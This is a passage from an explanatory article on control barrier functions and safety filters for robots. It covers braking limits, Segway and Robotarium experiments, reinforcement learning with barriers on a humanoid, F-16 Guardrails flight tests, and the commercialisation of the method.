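If the brakes can deliver only 3 metres per second squared, the program has no solution, even though full braking would stop the robot in $v^2/6 = 1.5$ metres, half a metre short of the wall. Raising both rates to 3 only delays the problem. The filter then lets the robot coast at first, but if the nominal controller keeps pushing towards the wall, the filter requires braking at 3.3 metres per second squared a third of a second later.

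For DURUS, Nguyen and colleagues let the quadratic program adjust the second decay rate, $p_2$, at a penalty. This enlarges the set of states where a solution exists, but it does not help here, because $\nu_1$ is exactly zero when $p_1 = 1.5$. Changing $p_2$ therefore has no effect, and the required braking is still 4.5.

The tutorial's alternative is to build the input limit into $h$. It separates the *allowable set*, where some function $\rho(x)$ is zero or more, from the safe set, which may be smaller. The engineer chooses an evading manoeuvre $\beta$, such as braking hard or swerving, and defines

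$$h(x) = \inf_{\tau \ge 0} \rho\big(\phi_\beta(\tau, x)\big),$$

where $\phi_\beta(\tau, x)$ is the state after $\tau$ seconds of the manoeuvre, starting from $x$. The value of $h$ is the smallest margin the system would ever have if it began the manoeuvre now. While the manoeuvre is under way $h$ cannot fall, because the lowest point of the remaining path is never below the lowest point of the whole path. The manoeuvre itself therefore always satisfies the CBF condition, and it respects the input limits by design.

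For the robot at the wall, with full braking as the manoeuvre, this gives

$$h = 10 - x - \frac{v^2}{6} \quad \text{for } v \ge 0,$$

the distance that would be left after stopping. At $x = 8$ and 3 metres per second, $h$ is 0.5. With $\alpha(h) = h$ the filter requires $u \le -2.5$, which the brakes can deliver.

The idea came from work on fixed-wing aircraft, which cannot stop in the air. In *Composition of Safety Constraints For Fixed-Wing Collision Avoidance Amidst Limited Communications*, Squires, Pierpaoli and colleagues show why the distance between such aircraft does not work as a barrier function by itself. Two aircraft flying directly toward each other at the same altitude, exactly the minimum distance apart, are still in the allowable set, but no input within their limits can keep them there.

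The tutorial cites the 2018 conference version of that article for this result. In the longer version, Squires and colleagues report an error in a lemma of the conference paper and restate the theorem that relied on it. The new theorem guarantees the CBF condition inside the safe set. To extend this guarantee outside the set, they also require that $L_g h$ is not zero on the boundary and that the manoeuvre does not use all the available input. Full braking does use all of it, which matters in the wall example if something pushes the robot past the wall and it comes to rest there. No acceleration then makes $h$ increase immediately, so the filter has no valid command to bring the robot back.

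Formulas as simple as the one for braking are rare. Without one, the controller has to simulate the manoeuvre and estimate the gradient of $h$ numerically, which takes a lot of computation when there are many state variables.

If polynomials describe the system, the limit and the manoeuvre, a computer can search for $h$ instead. The search relies on the fact that a sum of squared polynomials is never negative. Ames and colleagues give two sum-of-squares conditions. One keeps the safe set inside the allowable set, and the other makes the manoeuvre satisfy the CBF condition. The unknown coefficients of $h$ multiply other unknowns, so the usual procedure fixes some unknowns, solves for the rest, and then swaps the two groups. Clark (2021), in *Verification and Synthesis of Control Barrier Functions*, gives an exact sum-of-squares test for whether a polynomial is a CBF, but only for unlimited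 inputs. Jiang and Clark (2026), in *Verification Framework for the Union of Control Barrier Functions*, include input limits. They cover an irregular safe region with several simple CBFs because verifying a single complicated one takes too much computation. In their experiments, this gave a larger safe region than high-degree polynomials did.

The tutorial's automotive demonstration includes a stopping distance too, but sideways. To keep a vehicle in its lane, Ames and colleagues use

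$$h_{lk} = d_{max} - \text{sign}(v_{lat})\,y_{lat} - \frac{v_{lat}^2}{2a_{max}},$$

where $y_{lat}$ is the distance from the centre of the lane, $d_{max}$ is the largest distance allowed, $v_{lat}$ is the sideways speed and $a_{max}$ is the greatest sideways acceleration. The last term is the distance the vehicle needs to stop its drift. Strictly speaking, $h_{lk}$ is not continuously differentiable, as Definition 2 requires, because it jumps when the drift changes direction away from the centre line.

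The barrier for cruise control is $D - \tau v_f$, where $D$ is the gap, $v_f$ is the follower's speed and $\tau$ is the minimum time gap. With $\tau = 1.8$ seconds, keeping the barrier nonnegative is the half-the-speedometer rule again, which a car with weak brakes cannot always follow.

The experiment used small wheeled laboratory robots called Kheperas instead of cars. One robot followed another along a lane, controlled by a version of the CLF-CBF QP that treated speed and path as goals and the two barriers as strict limits. Both barrier functions stayed non-negative, in simulation and on the robots. This shows that physical robots can satisfy both constraints at once, but small robots indoors cannot test tyre grip or braking at road speed.

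### Reachability and the Segway

A safe set built from an evading manoeuvre contains only the states from which that manoeuvre keeps the system within its limits. Reachability analysis instead considers every possible input. In the Hamilton–Jacobi version, a computer lays a grid over the states and finds those from which some sequence of inputs can keep the system within its limits.

The tutorial's third demonstration comes from the 2018 paper *Towards a Framework for Realizable Safety Critical Control through Active Set Invariance*. Gurriet, Singletary and colleagues applied this method to a Ninebot Segway that they had rebuilt, keeping only the chassis and the motors. Ames and colleagues describe the work as the first experimental evaluation of CBFs on a robot that is not statically stable, meaning that it falls over if left alone.

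The state has three variables: forward speed, tilt $\varphi$ and rate of tilt. The input is the motor voltage, between −15 and 15 volts. The tilt had to stay within $\pm\pi/12$ radians, or 15 degrees, the speed within 5 metres per second and the rate of tilt within $2\pi$ radians per second. The obvious candidates are

$$h_1 = \frac{\pi}{12} - \varphi, \qquad h_2 = \varphi + \frac{\pi}{12}.$$

(The tutorial prints a minus sign in $h_2$, which would classify an upright Segway as unsafe.) These two functions don't account for the voltage limit or the other bounds. A Segway tilted at 14 degrees and tipping fast counts as safe under both, even though its motors may be too weak to stop it from falling.

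The team computed the safe set on a grid with 75 points along each axis, then fitted a polynomial to the result to give the filter a formula for $h$. The tutorial does not mention any check that the fitted polynomial satisfies the CBF condition, so the formal guarantee for the grid result does not automatically apply to the filter. The team did the heavy computation in advance, and during operation a small onboard computer solved the quadratic program in 0.4 milliseconds on average.

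In one test, the nominal controller's target tilt swung back and forth beyond 15 degrees. The Segway stayed within the limit with the filter on and exceeded it with the filter off. In another, someone kicked the Segway, which stayed upright with the filter and fell over without it. The Segway demonstration is the most informative in the tutorial because it compares results with and without the filter. But the tutorial gives no number of trials or failure rate for any of the four demonstrations, so the reader cannot tell how often the filter would keep the Segway upright after a kick of that strength.

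The method scales badly because each additional state variable multiplies the number of grid points by 75. The Segway model has three state variables, so its grid needs 421,875 points. A model with six would need about 178 billion points, and the DURUS model, which has 46, would need more than $10^{86}$.

One way to avoid the grid is to use a backup controller, as in *A Scalable Controlled Set Invariance Framework with Practical Safety Guarantees*. The engineer finds a small set that is known to be safe and a controller that steers the system into it, much like an evading manoeuvre with a fixed destination. Safari and Hoagg (2026), in *Predicted-Flow Control Barrier Functions for Real-Time Safe Optimal Control*, object that the resulting safe set is often small because one fixed controller does all the steering. Their method keeps the backup set but continually revises the planned route to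 it, and they prove that the optimisation always has a solution. In 100 trials with a wheeled robot among dense obstacles, the method had no safety violations, and it reached the goal more often and with less computation than a predictive controller and two CBF filters.

*Set-Based Control Barrier Functions and Safety Filters* (2025) represents safe sets as geometric shapes, such as polytopes, which have flat faces, and demonstrates this on a chain of masses and springs with many state variables. These methods avoid the grid, but someone still has to supply a backup set or a safe set of the right shape.

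### Several limits at once

The last demonstration used the Robotarium, a testbed at Georgia Tech that researchers can use remotely. Six wheeled robots had to monitor a rectangular area for longer than their simulated batteries would last, while two other robots moved through it as obstacles.

Each robot had to keep enough energy to reach a charging station and must not overcharge. With $E$ as the energy in the battery and $E_{need}(p)$ as the energy needed to reach a station from position $p$, the barriers are

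$$h_c = E - E_{min} - E_{need}(p), \qquad h_o = E_{max} - E.$$

Each pair of robots also has a barrier to prevent collisions, $\|p_i - p_j\|^2 - \Delta^2$, where $\Delta$ is the minimum allowed distance between them. Ames and colleagues combine all the barriers into one function by taking their minimum. This minimum is non-negative exactly when every barrier is, so one CBF condition can cover them all.

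However, the minimum has a kink wherever two barriers are equal, so it has no ordinary gradient there. The tutorial relies on a theory of nonsmooth barrier functions by Glotfelter, Cortés and Egerstedt. Glotfelter's *Specification Composition and Controller Synthesis for Robotic Systems* (2019) develops this theory further, using the minimum for "and" and the maximum for "or". The resulting commands may jump, so Theorem 2, which assumes a Lipschitz controller, does not apply. Glotfelter proves safety for such controllers separately.

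The same quadratic program handles the monitoring task as an additional barrier constraint. A cost $J$ adds up the squared distance from each point of the area to the robot responsible for it, weighted by the point's importance, and the task barrier is $h_t = -J$. Six robots cannot bring $J$ to zero over a whole area, so the set $h_t \ge 0$ is empty. The tutorial therefore cannot justify this barrier, as it does, by the second half of Theorem 2, under which a system outside the set moves towards it. The program relaxes the constraint with a slack variable, as it does for a control Lyapunov function, and the constraint lowers $J$ when safety and energy permit. The tutorial's snapshots show the robots covering the area and charging at six stations.

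Squires and colleagues point out that the minimum of several valid CBFs is not necessarily a valid CBF. Suppose a robot has just enough energy to reach its station and another robot stands in the way. The robot must go forward to satisfy the energy barrier, but doing so would violate the distance barrier, so no command satisfies both. Cohen, Lavretsky and Ames (2025), in *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions*, observe that most results concern a single CBF. They study lower and upper bounds on each of several outputs, in systems where the inputs can steer those outputs independently. The blocked robot is a different case because a single motion has to satisfy both of its limits.

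## Citations and influence since 2019

In June 2026 the document service UPDF listed 2,148 citations for the tutorial by Ames and colleagues, or about 300 a year since it came out. This number is a poor measure of the tutorial's own contribution, because researchers who cite it may be crediting earlier papers that it summarises.

Some works cite the tutorial only as a general reference on CBFs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites the tutorial and two later papers when introducing CBFs as a way to keep a system inside a safe set. For the discrete-time version of the theory, it credits a 2017 paper by Agrawal and Sreenath instead.

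*CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) divides the credit more precisely. It cites the 2017 article for barrier functions and for the theorem that a controller which meets the condition keeps the safe set invariant, and it cites the tutorial for the safety filter. This seems fair, since the article has the proofs and the tutorial presents the filter in a form that an engineer with an existing controller can copy.

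### Later surveys

The tutorial is short, and most later surveys expand on one part of it. *Safety and Efficiency in Robotics* (2022), from two Italian universities and Caltech, introduces the subject to readers with a basic background in control, using simple examples and source code to simulate them. *A survey on the control Lyapunov function and control barrier function* (2023), a 19-page journal article by Li, Wen and colleagues, covers both kinds of function together. Garg and colleagues focus on practical problems, such as noisy measurements and slow updates, that the tutorial's main theorem assumes do not occur.

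Panja's *Survey Paper on Control Barrier Functions* (2024) follows the tutorial most closely. It starts with safety and liveness, then covers Nagumo's theorem, barrier certificates and control Lyapunov functions before introducing the CBF condition, in much the same order as the tutorial. Unlike the tutorial, however, it takes $\alpha$ from the class $\mathcal{K}$ functions, which are defined only for $h \ge 0$. Its condition is therefore undefined outside the safe set and does not force a system that has left the set to return, as the tutorial's version does.

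Panja's main addition is the adaptive CBF, for systems with unknown constants such as a mass or a drag coefficient. The model becomes

$$\dot x = f(x) + F(x)\theta^* + g(x)u,$$

where $\theta^*$ contains the unknown constants and $F$ describes how they affect the motion. The controller keeps an estimate of $\theta^*$ and revises it during operation, and the safe set changes with the estimate. But the basic adaptive condition in the survey has zero on its right-hand side instead of $-\alpha(h)$. This brings back the older rule that the margin may never shrink. Panja also lists newer variants, including some that use recorded data to narrow down the unknown constants.

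### Barriers in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program called a policy chooses a robot's actions, and training adjusts the policy by trial and error to collect more of a numerical reward. The policy is usually a neural network too complicated to analyse directly. The safety filter suits such policies because it needs only the nominal controller's command, not an explanation of how the controller chose it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the filter in this role, with the policy's action in place of $k(x)$. It also mentions a use outside robotics, in which learned barrier functions help route network traffic within quality limits for each class of service.

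An engineer can attach the filter to a finished policy, but Yang and colleagues at Caltech, including Ames, see two drawbacks. A policy that has never encountered the filter may keep proposing commands that need correction, which can make the robot overly cautious. The filter also needs computing time and a good estimate of the robot's state, both of which are limited on a humanoid robot. The usual alternative is to penalise unsafe actions in the reward, which discourages them without preventing them, and the result depends heavily on the size of the penalty.

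CBF-RL uses both methods during training and then removes the filter. At each step of a simulated run the policy proposes a velocity $v_p$. The filter finds the nearest velocity $v_s$ for which $\nabla h \cdot v_s \ge -\alpha h$, with $\alpha$ here a positive constant, and the simulated robot moves at $v_s$. Because there is only one linear constraint, the filter can use the explicit formula instead of solving an optimisation problem, which matters when 4,096 simulations run in parallel. The reward then gets an extra term:

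$$r_{\text{cbf}} = \min\big(\nabla h\cdot v_p + \alpha h,\ 0\big) + \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|v_p - v_s\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right) - 1.$$

The first part measures how badly the proposal broke the barrier condition. The rest is a penalty between 0 and 1 that grows with the size of the correction, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly it grows. If the filter had nothing to correct, the whole term is zero.

When the robot is at $x = 8$ metres, moving towards the wall at $x = 10$ metres with $\alpha = 1$, the filter cuts a proposed speed of 3 metres per second to 2. The first part of the reward term is then −1 and, with $\sigma = 0.5$ as in the team's navigation experiment, the rest is −0.98. That experiment multiplies the sum by 100, so this step would reduce the reward by 198, whereas hitting an obstacle reduces it by 1. A proposed speed of 2 metres per second would bring no penalty. Training therefore strongly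 favours commands that the filter would not change.

Simulators advance in small time steps, so the team also had to show that a continuous-time condition still works there. In discrete time, the natural requirement is that $h$ keep at least a fixed fraction of its value from one step to the next. Theorem 1 of *CBF-RL* gives almost that. For a robot whose velocity the controller sets directly, and which stays in a bounded region, a controller that satisfies the barrier condition achieves

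$$h(q_k) \ge (1 - \alpha\Delta t)^k\, h(q_0) - \frac{\mu(\Delta t)}{\alpha\,\Delta t},$$

where $q_k$ is the robot's position after $k$ steps of length $\Delta t$, and $\mu$ bounds the error from treating $h$ as linear within a step. The last term shrinks to zero as the steps get shorter. For a flat wall it is zero already, because $h$ is linear. The theorem also needs $\alpha\Delta t$ to be greater than zero and at most one, which is easy to arrange with steps of 0.005 seconds, the length that the team used for its humanoid.

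Yang and colleagues then tested which parts of the method mattered. They trained policies to steer a point-like robot to a goal among randomly placed obstacles in two dimensions, and ran each policy in 1,000 new environments. The table gives the percentage of runs that succeeded.

| What training included | Filter on in the test | Filter off in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and safety reward | 99.0 | 92.7 |
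| Filter only | 98.8 | 38.7 |
| Safety reward only | not tested | 91.9 |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4 |

The policy trained with only the filter did very badly once the filter was off, even worse than the policy with no safety training. During training, the filter had corrected the policy's mistakes without lowering its reward, so the policy had little chance to learn from them.

With the filter off, the combined method beat the safety reward alone by only 0.8 percentage points, which is within the range of chance for 1,000 runs. Nearly all of the improvement over the policy not trained for safety therefore seems to come from the reward. When the team added random errors to the robot's motion, scaled to 20% of its top speed, the combination had a clearer advantage, succeeding in 91.7% of runs against 87.6% for the reward alone. The filter also prevented safety violations during training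 and made learning faster, which the table does not show.

The team ran the hardware tests on the Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid robot. A neural network with three hidden layers controlled the 12 joints of its lower body, sending new target positions 50 times a second. The team trained the policies entirely in simulation and ran them on the robot without further training or a runtime filter.

In one task, the robot had to avoid obstacles even when the operator's velocity command pointed straight at them. The robot located them with a depth camera and treated each as a cylinder, and $h$ was the distance between the robot and the nearest one. In the tests, the robot changed its velocity and went around them.

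The other task was climbing stairs, where a common failure is that the robot hits its toe on the next riser. Here $h$ was the horizontal distance from the moving foot to a vertical plane at that riser. The robot had no camera view of the stairs and relied on sensing its own body. It climbed 14-centimetre steps made of wooden pallets, and rough and smooth concrete stairs outdoors. On stairs 30 centimetres high, the robot got up and down using the policy with barrier training, but caught its feet and stumbled using a policy without it. Yang and colleagues do not give the number of attempts, so the failure rate on the real robot is unknown.

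### The guarantee without the filter

The formal guarantee holds for any policy while the filter is on, because the filter checks every command, but it no longer applies once the filter is off. Theorem 1 of *CBF-RL* covers only controllers that satisfy the barrier condition at every state. Training encourages a network to do this, but Yang and colleagues do not prove that their networks do. In simulation, switching off the filter raised the number of failures from about 10 in 1,000 runs to about 73, which suggests that the networks do not satisfy the condition at every state.

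So "internalizing" safety, as Yang and colleagues call it, means that the policy usually behaves well in situations similar to its training, which is weaker than safety in the tutorial's sense. That may still be a reasonable trade for a humanoid. Yang and colleagues argue that noisy state estimates make a runtime filter hard to use on a real robot, and that a policy can learn to act safely on noisy observations. But they did not run the G1 with a filter for comparison, so their experiments do not show which option is safer on hardware.

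Even a runtime filter would not have given the G1 a full safety guarantee. The obstacle barrier models the robot as a point whose velocity the controller can choose freely. A walking robot cannot change its velocity instantly, so a proof for the simplified model applies to the real robot only to the extent that it can follow the commanded velocity.

Notomista, Egerstedt and Sreenath also moved towards learning. Notomista and Egerstedt co-wrote with others a 2022 paper that combined reinforcement learning with robust CBFs, which allow for errors in the model. Yang and colleagues group it with methods that improve reliability under uncertainty but add a lot of complexity and computation. Sreenath's recent work on learned control of legged robots includes a 2025 article on bipedal walking and work on a humanoid that plays table tennis. Yang and colleagues cite both as examples of research that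 focuses mostly on performance or expressive movement, and they want to add barrier functions to this kind of work.

### From the F-16 to commercial robots

In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) flew a control barrier function (CBF) filter called Guardrails on the VISTA, a modified F-16 fighter jet, in collaboration with the US Air Force Test Pilot School. As far as they know, this was the first CBF-based controller on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft.

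Fighter jets already have automatic protection against hitting the ground. The existing system predicts the aircraft's path and, if it expects a crash, takes over, rolls the wings level and pulls up. Guardrails is meant to intervene more gently. It relies on a backup controller, here a manoeuvre such as a return to level flight, and on the small safe set that goes with it. During the flight, a computer repeatedly simulates what would happen over the next $T$ seconds if the manoeuvre began immediately. The margin is

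$$h_I(x) = \min\Big\{h_b\big(\phi_b(T,x)\big),\ \min_{0\le\tau\le T} h\big(\phi_b(\tau,x)\big)\Big\},$$

where $\phi_b(\tau, x)$ is the simulated state after $\tau$ seconds. The function $h$ describes the limit to respect, such as a minimum altitude, and $h_b$ describes the small backup set. If $h_I$ is zero or more, the aircraft can reach the backup set in time without breaking the limit on the way. The simulation can stop after $T$ seconds because the backup set takes care of everything after that.

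The big departure is in the filter. A quadratic program would need the gradient of $h_I$, which takes too much computation for a realistic aircraft model. Guardrails mixes two commands instead:

$$u = (1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{pilot}} + \lambda\,k_b(x).$$

Here $k_b$ is the backup manoeuvre, and $\lambda$ rises from 0, where the pilot has full control, to 1, where the manoeuvre does, as the aircraft approaches the edge of the region from which it can still recover. If the pilot commanded a climb and the manoeuvre required an equally strong descent command, the two would cancel at $\lambda = 0.5$. Because the mixture always lies between the two commands, it may not be the safe command closest to the pilot's, which a quadratic program would find. However, the method never uses a gradient, so it can handle limits with kinks, including several limits combined in a single function.

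The team flew fourteen test scenarios over five flights, with limits on acceleration, altitude and the area in which the aircraft could fly, alone and in combination. The aircraft stayed within the limits in every test, including those in which the pilot tried to break them. This is much stronger evidence than tests on small robots in a laboratory, though fourteen scenarios are too few to estimate how often a rare failure would occur.

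Singletary worked on the Segway experiment that the tutorial reproduces and is chief executive of 3Laws, a company that sells safety software for robots. The Robot Report described Ames as a co-founder in February 2024. Singletary recommends in *The Case for a Safety-First Foundation in Embodied AI* that CBF-based collision avoidance be built into a robot from the start, so that developers can try new algorithms without endangering people or equipment. The podcast Machine Minds lists warehouse robots, aircraft and cars among the machines 3Laws intends its software for. Because Singletary has a product to sell, the flight tests are better evidence for the method than the company's own account.

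Handley reports in *Los robots humanoides ya pueden bailar, correr y pelear* (Gizmodo's Spanish edition, October 2026) that Amazon bought 3Laws that year and that Ames now also directs the Safe Autonomy Frontiers lab at Amazon Robotics. Amazon has advertised for a research scientist to develop CBF theory at the lab, which is meant to produce a "universal safety layer" for mobile robots, robot arms, quadrupeds and humanoids. It has also advertised for a manager in Pasadena who can turn the research into production systems (*Applied Science Manager, Safe Autonomy, SAF Lab*). The advertisements are evidence that Amazon is investing in the method, but they don't establish that its robots already depend on it.

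The advertisement for the research scientist calls the lab's leader "the inventor of control barrier functions". This is too generous, because Wieland and Allgöwer defined them in 2007. MIT's LIDS laboratory, which hosted a talk by Ames in October 2025, more accurately credits him with having "pioneered" CBFs and safety filters.

Handley reports Ames's warning that companies are making humanoid robots more agile without paying enough attention to the people around them. A household robot, for instance, should be able to notice a pet running in front of its feet and change direction without falling over. Ames compares the situation with the early years of self-driving cars and wants both clear standards and systems that intervene automatically before a robot does something dangerous. Handley writes that CBFs can provide a protective layer between the AI that directs a robot and the robot's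 movements, and that Ames's team has tested related technology on drones, four-legged robots and an F-16. The F-16 flights are only indirect evidence for that use, because a human pilot gave the commands, but they do show that the filter can handle commands chosen to defeat it.

Commands can also come from a language model. MBZUAI's *Commencement 2026* (2026), a profile of the robotics graduate Salamah Almazrouei, describes CBFs as a safety layer for robots that receive instructions from such models, which may suggest unsafe or physically impossible movements. The language model replaces only the nominal controller, or the operator who instructs it, so the state is still the robot's position and speed, the model of its motion is the same, and $h$ still describes a physical limit. The guarantee therefore covers the movement and not the purpose of the instruction. A filter that keeps a robot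 half a metre away from people would not stop it from bringing a patient the wrong medicine.
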